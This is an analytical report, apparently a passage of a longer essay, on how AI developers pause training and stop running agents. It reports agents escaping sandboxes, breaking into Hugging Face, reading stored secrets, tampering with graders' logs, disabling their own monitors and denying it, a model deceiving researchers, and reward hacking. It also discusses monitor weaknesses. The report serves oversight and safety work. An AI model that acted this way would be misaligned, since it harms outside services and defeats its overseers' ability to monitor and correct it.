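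Twenty-three days after the restart, an internal model in training reached the internet without authorisation. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and used a gap in network filtering to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and about two and a half hours passed before it ended. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days.

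Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI published its reasons on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built offline environments, in which models work with stored copies of web pages, and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The researchers gave these agents code and hints, as Exame notes, which tests the environments harder than a blind search would. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the flaws and tightened the network.

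Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's claim that its tests found no way of getting online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, and the company accepts that future models may find other gaps. Still, a successful attack that led to repairs is better evidence than a list of new rules, which was most of what OpenAI had offered for the August restart.

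On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

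While training was paused, OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Customers still had access to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

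OpenAI never lifted the block on GPT-6.1 and instead released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Such filters address misuse by people, whereas GPT-6.1 had exceeded its own authority. The extra monitoring may help with that. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6.2 follows users' directions more closely when it produces documents and spreadsheets, but a model that does so could still open files without permission.

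### Anthropic's paused evaluations and training tasks

Anthropic's summer blocks began with its tests of cyber capability. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. This kind of block deprives a developer of results it needs to decide whether a model is safe to release.

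Anthropic says that before resuming internal evaluations, it built a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used some configuration errors. External evaluations resumed under practices for the testing organisations that include checking the isolation before every evaluation, stating in the prompt what is off limits and monitoring each run live.

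Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a practice task and the software that runs and scores it. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier. Blocking individual environments is more precise than OpenAI's two-week pause because sound tasks can return to use while the developer repairs the rest, but it works only if the developer can tell which tasks are sound.

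The company had used such blocks earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to find ways of earning rewards without completing its tasks. Training restarted from a copy saved before the model had learned to do this. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because its staff were producing new ones faster than its reviewers could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it.

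The April freeze had a clear condition for lifting, and Anthropic enforced it task by task. But the company suspects that flawed environments it missed may have contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

### Whether to promise a pause in advance

In all these cases, the company chose when to begin and end the block. OpenAI commits to slowing or stopping work whenever it decides that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but that decision is OpenAI's own. Critics object that a company under commercial pressure will tend to find the risk acceptable. One remedy is to set the conditions for a pause in advance, so that executives have less to decide once a delay has become expensive.

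Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards should keep up with its models' capabilities, barred the company from training a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that guarantee, according to Security Careers Help, a website that summarises reporting by TIME magazine. Anthropic now promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a way to chart its highest-priority safety goals in public.

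The promise to delay is much narrower than the one it replaced, because both conditions have to hold. If Anthropic believed that its next model might be catastrophic but a competitor was equally advanced, the policy would not require a delay. A delay could also end because the company had used up its lead, even if the danger remained the same.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors pressed ahead. If one developer stops and the others don't, another company still builds the dangerous model, perhaps a less careful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a related argument against stopping altogether, which is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that careful developers can build it safely. He also believes that a leading company can pull others towards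 safer practices, since recruits and customers reward them, and that this influence weakens if the company falls behind. He still wants slower progress, and had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this strategy is safe enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replies that Anthropic's race to the front encourages other companies to race too, and that even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every developer could meet the standard of matching or surpassing competitors and still be unsafe.

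Another objection is that outsiders can't check a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin training. The company told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, before it presented the delay to the public as safety leadership. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

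Outside evaluators could answer much of this objection. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm when a training run was due to start and whether it did, but that would not give them the power to keep the run on hold.

Voluntarily holding back a model has sometimes reduced a developer's lead over competitors. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead. But the company's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic could also rewrite its original Responsible Scaling Policy when it no longer wanted to be bound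 by it, which shows the limit of a binding promise by a single company.

A law would be harder for a company to rewrite and would also bind its domestic competitors, which answers Anthropic's main objection to acting alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei now supports a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve accordingly. The difficulty would then be choosing the thresholds and deciding who measures models against them.

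### What a block leaves in place

A block cannot recall what a model has already made public. OpenAI quickly closed the long-horizon model's public contest entry, but other participants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced by building on its method during a test by the company Prime Intellect. This leak was harmless because it only helped people train a small model faster, but a working attack method would have spread just as easily.

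A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access by refusing every customer request. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), it can stop offering the download and issue a warning, but it cannot switch off the copies other people already have.

Blocking a new version can also leave people with an older one that behaves worse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to. Holding Astra back would have left customers with Sol, though that might still have been the right choice, because Astra is much better at breaking into systems and a rare failure could do more harm. The developer has to compare the blocked model with the one people will use in the meantime.

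A block on public release does not cover the developer's own use of the model. The model that reached an outside chatbot in September was still in training, so no rule about release would have prevented this.

How a block affects agents that are already running depends on which version it covers and how the developer applies it. Suppose the retailer's database agent starts running on version 4 of a model on Friday evening, and at midnight the developer blocks version 5. The agent carries on, even if version 4 has the same fault. If the developer also blocks version 4 but refuses only new sessions, the agent continues using the faulty version until it finishes. If the developer refuses every request, the agent stops partway through transferring the customer records, and the developer probably doesn't know that a transfer is under way. The developer could reduce the damage by giving customers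 a deadline to finish or hand over their work before the block takes effect, but only if the fault is mild enough to tolerate until then.

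## How a stop is triggered: monitors, thresholds and time limits

A stop begins when a person orders it, when the agent crosses a fixed limit, or when a monitor flags the agent's actions as harmful. The retailer's agent halted at 2 a.m. because a monitor wrongly flagged its actions as harmful.

A person often has the best information about whether to stop an agent. The engineer who ordered the transfer would have recognised it at once, and Summer Yue knew that her agent should not be deleting email. But the person has to be watching to step in, and long-running agents are useful largely because nobody needs to watch them.

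A fixed limit is a number that someone chooses in advance, such as $500 of spending, 50 failed calls in a row or 1,000 identical requests in an hour. Ordinary software can do the counting, so the trigger is fast, takes little computing power and is easy to test. A limit of 20 deletions without fresh approval would probably have saved most of Yue's inbox. It would also interrupt a user who wanted 5,000 newsletters deleted, because it depends only on the number of deletions and not on what the user wants.

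The limit can be a single event if no legitimate task would cause that event. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists "deception-based tripwires" among the company's additions to its research systems. A common tripwire is a decoy, such as a password that no task requires. An agent that tries the password has almost certainly strayed from its task, so the decoy causes few wrong stops. However, it catches only the agents that find it.

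A monitor estimates from the agent's activity whether something is wrong. Unlike a simple count of calls, it can detect a theft that takes only three calls and allow a legitimate transfer that takes three million, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Some monitors check an action before it happens. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second model checks each tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or refers it to the user. No damage accumulates while the user decides, but an agent can do plenty of harm with calls that don't need elevated permissions.

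### ServiceNow's limit on repeated work

ServiceNow sells software for running companies' help desks and other internal services. Customers can set a trigger that starts an AI agent whenever a record, such as a support ticket, meets some condition. If the condition is badly written, the same ticket can start the agent repeatedly, and the customer pays each time. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that detects these repeated starts.

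By default, a record counts as a problem once it has started the same agent five times in 24 hours. A trigger counts as a runaway for that day if at least 25 records reach this number. A program checks the log once a day and acts on the number of consecutive days on which the trigger has been a runaway. Customers can change all of these numbers, and they choose what happens next from three modes:

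| Mode | Day 1 and day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Logging only | Logging only |
| Warn only (the default) | A warning email each day | A final warning, and the trigger stays on |
| Enforce | A warning email each day | A final warning, and the feature turns the trigger off |

Even in enforce mode, a faulty trigger will start at least 375 conversations before the feature turns it off (25 records, five times a day, for three days). A trigger that ran 1,000 times a day on each of 24 records would start 24,000 conversations daily without a warning, because the threshold is 25 records. These thresholds are meant to avoid wasted spending, and they are more sensible for that purpose, since a few hundred unnecessary conversations may cost less than turning off a trigger that a help desk relies on. They would be far too lax for an agent that might delete a database.

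The feature also fails open. Logging a start never interrupts the conversation, so if the logging breaks, the agent keeps working and the count is presumably too low.

Turning off a trigger is a latched stop, and turning it back on resets the count to day 1. The reset is reasonable after a repair, since the old activity would otherwise count against a trigger that now works. But if an administrator turns the trigger back on without fixing the condition, the fault can continue for about three more days and start another 375 conversations.

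ServiceNow's documentation lists the same three emails for warn-only mode, which is the default, and enforce mode. The third email has the subject "Trigger inactive". If the software follows the documentation, a customer who never changed the default will receive this misleading email on day 3, while the trigger is still running.

### OpenAI's monitoring chain

A fixed limit would have been little use against the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because hard cybersecurity tests involve large numbers of strange requests even when an agent behaves. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that works in stages:

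1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.
2. When a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators take over. They examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
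3. The system issues an alert. OpenAI aims for this to happen within 30 minutes of the monitoring first surfacing the concern.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night.
5. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

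The investigators use more computing power than the detectors, so running them only on suspicious sessions saves money. The overhead is still roughly 20 percent by OpenAI's estimate, and it varies considerably between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the total cost.

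The most important feature of the chain is that OpenAI's rule halts the work unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. In many organisations, an engineer who wants to halt expensive work has to prove there is a problem first. OpenAI's rule protects against hesitation, but a person still has to carry out the pause. According to the technical report, OpenAI is working on a way to terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short period, which would be a form of dead man's switch.

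OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company told two members of Congress in early September that its engineers were developing such capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

### The claim about the July breach

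OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents first executed code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by 10 July. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach came on 19 July.

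The claim is plausible because the agents wrote down much of what they were doing. One noted that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others called themselves a swarm. Any competent monitor reading this should have raised an alarm. Some agents also tried to tamper with their outputs and logs to fool the automated graders, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

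But recognising a known incident is easier than catching a new one. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what investigators had learned to make the monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the company has tested it on the case it was tuned for. A fair test would use incidents its developers had never seen, including some in which the model's written reasoning shows no sign of the behaviour.

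OpenAI also has not said how many other pages the system would have sent in the same weeks. That number is needed to judge the system, because a monitor that paged staff every hour, mostly with false alarms, would have paged them before the breach too.

Paging someone doesn't stop anything by itself, either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and in June staff decided not to stop an evaluation after an alert (covered in the next section). The 30-minute rule makes staff less likely to repeat that decision, but no one can tell from replaying the logs how tired people would have responded to another alert on 10 July.

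### Failures since September

An early test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. A person was reviewing the alert within about 20 minutes, but the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. That may help explain why two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it manually.

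If staff had applied the 30-minute rule from the moment of review, the run would have paused within about 50 minutes of the agent's act. An automatic stop that only partly works may therefore be worse than none, because people wait for it or assume all is well when it doesn't trigger. Staff instructions should set a time after which staff end the run themselves, whatever the software was supposed to do.

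The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases in which agents interfered with monitoring during OpenAI's internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then denied it. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It does not yet know whether the models were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

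A monitor that is off raises no alerts, so to the people on call, the agent appears to be behaving well. The remedy is to make the control fail closed, so that the agent stops unless it keeps receiving a signal from a program it has no permission to change. This is easy to arrange for an agent that edits spreadsheets but harder for one that maintains the company's testing software.

### Adding up the delay

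The time between a harmful act and the end of the agent's access has four parts, and the incidents of 2026 give an idea of how long each can last.

| Part of the delay | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harmful act | The alert | Eight days between the first break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert of 19 July |
| Decision | The alert | The order to stop | About two and a half hours on 20 September, including the wait for an automatic stop |
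| Propagation | The order to stop | The end of every process | Ten days from 19 July until OpenAI had shut down the last known version of the model family |
| Remaining access | The end of the processes | The end of every working credential | 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, which OpenAI's staff removed on 20 July |

The shutdown took ten days to complete, although OpenAI began stopping the evaluations soon after the alert. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that all workloads using this family of models were shut down. They then found one more version that handled little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Like a scheduled task, a version that is rarely active is easy to miss.

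People can act much faster when they know where to look. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. That hour includes the time taken to decide on the stop and put it into effect, but not the time the model had been active before detection.

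OpenAI's two 30-minute periods also begin only once monitoring flags a concern. Even if everyone meets both targets, the agent may run for another hour before it is paused.

Suppose the retailer's agent really were stealing data, at the same 400,000 records an hour, and the retailer used OpenAI's time limits. The detectors flag the theft after 15 minutes, the alert takes the full 30 minutes, and staff use all of their 30 minutes. Ending the processes takes five minutes, and a token that nobody revoked stays valid for another 60.

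15 + 30 + 30 + 5 + 60 = 140 minutes

In that time, the agent and its programs could take about 933,000 records. Fully autonomous shutdown would remove the 30 minutes people take to decide, saving 200,000 of them. Cutting the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five would save about 367,000, even with the same monitor. Staff could also revoke the token when they end the processes, which would remove almost all of the last hour if the servers check for revocation.

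A company should therefore measure all four parts before it pays for a faster monitor. In July, detection took eight days, so making the decision half an hour sooner would have made almost no difference. In September, detection took minutes and nearly all the delay came afterwards.

### Why most stops can be wrong

Letting the monitor stop agents automatically would make the decision faster. How often it would then stop a harmless agent depends more on how rare harmful agents are than on the monitor's accuracy.

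Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Sessions | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,095 | about 998,905 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 stops, or about 9 percent, are correct. The monitor wrongly flags just one harmless session in a thousand, but the base rate, meaning the share of sessions that are harmful, is only about one in 10,000. Wrong stops therefore outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. For half of the stops to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless session in 10,500.

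The same monitor's stops are right more often where harm is common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, it would stop 9,500 of them along with 990 harmless ones, and about 91 percent of its stops would be right. An automatic stop is therefore easier to justify in a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model, where agents have often misbehaved, than among ordinary customers. A monitor's advertised accuracy is also of little use to a buyer unless the vendor says what sessions it was measured on.

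The assumed 95 percent detection rate is probably too high for agents that try to hide what they are doing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. Anthropic specially designed these attacks, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would catch everyday misbehaviour. If the monitor in the example caught only 50 percent of harmful sessions, it would stop 50 of them along with 1,000 harmless ones, and fewer than 5 percent of its stops would be correct.

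The share of harmful sessions that a monitor misses in real use is hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the missed sessions. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI, which monitors its internal coding agents, admitted it could not yet measure this rate confidently on open-ended real-world traffic. Wrong stops are easier to count because people complain about them, but companies rarely publish those numbers either, as a later section shows.

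### When a probable mistake is worth making

A monitor that is wrong 91 percent of the time sounds useless, but whether to act on it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged agent is doing harm, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless agent. Leaving the agent running costs *p* × *L* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is therefore better to stop when

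*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If a harmful session would cause $200,000 of damage and a wrong stop costs $2,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1 percent. About 9 percent of the flagged agents in the example are harmful, so the company should stop all of them if it knows nothing more about each one. The 95 correct stops prevent $19 million of damage and the 1,000 wrong ones cost $2 million, so a policy can be sensible even when most of its stops are wrong.

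The result changes if wrong stops are expensive. If halting an agent in the middle of a database move costs $40,000 in repairs and lost orders, the threshold rises to about 17 percent, and the same 1,000 wrong stops would cost $40 million, more than twice the damage prevented. With these numbers, stopping every flagged agent saves money only if a wrong stop costs less than about $19,000.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

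- *p* is a real probability. A monitor's score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of harm only if nine in ten sessions with that score have turned out to be harmful. The 9 percent is also an average, and some flagged agents will be far more suspicious than others.
- The stop prevents the whole loss. If the delay is so long that 80 percent of the damage has already happened, *L* falls to $40,000 and the threshold rises to nearly 5 percent.
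- A correct stop costs nothing. Halting an agent that is deleting records may be right and still leave a mess, and the cost of the mess should come off *L*.
- Average cost is a good guide. It may be a poor one for a loss that would bankrupt the company or cannot be reversed, and the company may leave out of *L* the damage to people outside it. The July agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face, not at OpenAI.
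- The only choices are to stop the agent or leave it running.

The last assumption is often false. A pause usually has a lower *C* than termination, so it is justified at a lower probability of harm. It also gives people time to check whether the alarm was correct, as with the monitor on OpenAI's long-horizon model.

By this reasoning, OpenAI's 30-minute rule is right to require a stop unless staff can prove conclusively that the alert is false. That amounts to setting a very low threshold for *p*, which suits a system where *L* could be a break-in at another company. But the suspected agent keeps running while staff look for the proof. If the work can resume afterwards without much loss, it would be better to pause the agent first and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to let it continue. For a large training run spread over thousands of chips, even a short pause might be disruptive enough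 to justify checking first.

### Alert fatigue

When alerts go to people instead of stopping agents directly, whether an agent is stopped depends on how those people respond. People who have seen many false alarms tend to check the next alert less carefully or dismiss it, which is called alert fatigue. This may be why Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

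If the million sessions in the example are one day's work and each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking the 1,095 alerts would take about 183 hours, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Those people would see more than ten false alerts for every real one. If they come to dismiss 30 percent of the correct alerts, they will stop only about 67 of the 95 harmful sessions the monitor flags. The other 28 or so would cost the company about $5.7 million, a loss that the monitor's error rate does not include.

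A stricter monitor could then do better even though it notices less. The figures below are invented, but they show how this happens.

| | Sensitive monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 30% |
| Correct alerts that staff dismiss | 30% | 5% |
| Harmful sessions that staff stop | about 67 | about 81 |

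With a fully automatic stop, the sensitive monitor would catch more bad sessions, 95 rather than 85, because there would be no reviewers to get tired. But the company would also have to deal with all 1,000 wrong stops, most of which a careful reviewer would have prevented. A company can also reduce the number of alerts by having a second, more thorough program check each one first, as OpenAI's investigators do. If that program dismissed 95 percent of the false alerts and kept 95 percent of the correct ones, staff would receive about 140 alerts, 90 of them correct, and about five more bad sessions would be missed. This works only if the two programs make different mistakes, and an investigator built from the same model as the detector might make the same ones.

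A company can also set different stop rules for different agents. The retailer could let the monitor pause a customer-service agent automatically, because a wrong pause delays one customer by a few minutes. For the database agent, the retailer could have the monitor block deletions immediately and page an engineer about anything else it flags. Under that rule, the monitor would have paged an engineer at 2 a.m. and the copying would have continued.

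## Who may stop an agent inside a company, and who may restart it

An engineer paged at night can do little about an agent unless the company has given them the authority to stop it and an account that can do so. They may also need to wake someone else, because the person who can halt an agent is often not the one who knows what it was supposed to do and can tell whether it is misbehaving.

### Seven possible holders

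Up to seven parties may be able to stop a business's agent. The table shows a common arrangement, but contracts and software settings can change it.

| Holder | What they can see | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | What the task was for, and the agent's messages | Usually only their own session |
| The team running the agent | Its logs, schedules and servers | Processes, sub-agents, and queued and scheduled jobs |
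| The security team | Alerts from many systems, often without the purpose of the task | Accounts, machines and network connections |
| The managers of the business that deployed it | Effects on customers, contracts and costs | Any agent the business runs, by an order to staff |
| The software vendor | Activity inside its own product | The product's functions, or a customer's account |
| The model developer | Text going to and from the model, where its terms allow | Model requests from a session, a customer or everyone |
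| The outside service the agent acts on | Requests that arrive, and the accounts they use | Access to its own systems |

In the retailer's case, the engineer who ordered the transfer knows it is legitimate but has gone home. The security team sees customer records leaving a server in bulk and can disable the agent's account within minutes, but may not know about the six o'clock task. Only the database team can readily delete that task and work out which server holds each customer's latest details. If the security team acts first, it should then call the database team.

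IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop an agent that is part of a business product. Often both can, because the vendor can suspend the product and the customer can revoke the agent's credentials. As a result, neither can keep the agent running against the other's wishes.

A veto is risky when its holder sees only part of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff investigating the July break-in sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead analyzed the logs on its own computers using GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public. A retailer that depends on one model developer could lose all its agents through a similar mistake, so it should know in advance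 whom to call or which other model to use.

### Stopping decisions in the Hugging Face incident

The technical report OpenAI published in August describes three chances its staff had to stop the company's agents before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a store of software packages as a message board, where agents that should have had no contact could leave each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board.

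On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. This was the clearest missed stop of the three, since they knew which evaluation was responsible and roughly what its agents were doing. They may have expected a hacking test to produce activity that looked like hacking. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the store the evening before, because responders found evidence of that only on 5 July.

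By then, the agents' heavy use had crashed the store. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had found and reported it to the store's developer. They repaired the compromised server competently, but the leaders in charge did not recognise the wider problem that agents were working together to get out of their test environments. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again, and they set up a new message board later that day.

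Restarting the work was arguably a worse decision than the one in June, because the work had already stopped and OpenAI only had to keep it stopped. Staff had repaired a flaw without changing the behaviour of the agents that had exploited it. OpenAI reports the restart in one sentence and does not say who approved it.

OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post uses "should". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either document. Acting on the signals could plausibly have prevented the breach, though, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face began after the July restart and would not have happened if cyber evaluations had stayed paused.

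Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation for METR and Redwood Research. The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They date the board to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July, which matches OpenAI's account. But OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of their work, and they did not try to confirm the claims in its report. The evidence for what staff knew and decided in May, June and early July therefore comes only from OpenAI. Axios and The Next Web also report the June decision, but they took it from OpenAI's report.

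Wijk and colleagues also found that OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these agents joined the message board. A hold on new launches would have kept them out without interrupting any work in progress. The power to impose such a hold is useful to give staff who are worried but not sure enough to stop everything.

### What Hugging Face could halt

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems without knowing whose they were. It closed the weaknesses they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

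According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. They do not know why, but this may have accidentally helped the containment.

Hugging Face knew a lot about what had happened on its own side, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 separate actions. But when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried them out. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

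The agents kept running at OpenAI after they were blocked at Hugging Face, and between 13 and 19 July they broke into more of OpenAI's research systems. An alert at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led responders to end the ExploitGym runs, but they did not begin until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created another administrator account. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had covered that alert, staff would have had to pause the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

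The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then barred ExploitGym from running at all. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it.

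An outside service can therefore protect itself quickly, but it needs the operator's help to stop the agent. Hugging Face could not ask for that help because it did not know whom to call.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A company can safely let more people stop an agent if it lets fewer people restart it. A wrong stop usually causes some delay, and someone can correct the mistake by restarting the agent, but a wrong restart can let a harmful agent do damage that nobody can undo. The same principle applies to machinery, where releasing an emergency stop button should only allow someone to start the machine by a separate action, not set it moving.

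Whoever approves a restart should be able to answer four questions:

- What caused the stop, and what has changed since?
- Has anyone seen similar behaviour before?
- What continued or changed while the agent was stopped?
- What would make the company stop it again?

If the approver had asked the second question around the company on 7 July, they might have learned of both the late-May observations and the June alert. A research team had the observations and on-call responders had the alert, so the approver would have had to ask outside the group that repaired the server.

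The approver should also not be someone whose deadline depends on the restart. But if every stop leads to three weeks of committee meetings, staff will hesitate to order one. A company can avoid this by setting a time limit for the review, such as an hour for a customer-service agent and a few days for a training run. If nobody finishes the review in time, the agent should stay stopped and the restart request should go to someone more senior.

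In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". Its plan also covers who may isolate systems and who decides whether to notify other companies. After the incident, OpenAI began reviewing each workload separately. This is already stricter than the blanket resumption on 7 July, because approval for one evaluation does not allow the others to restart.

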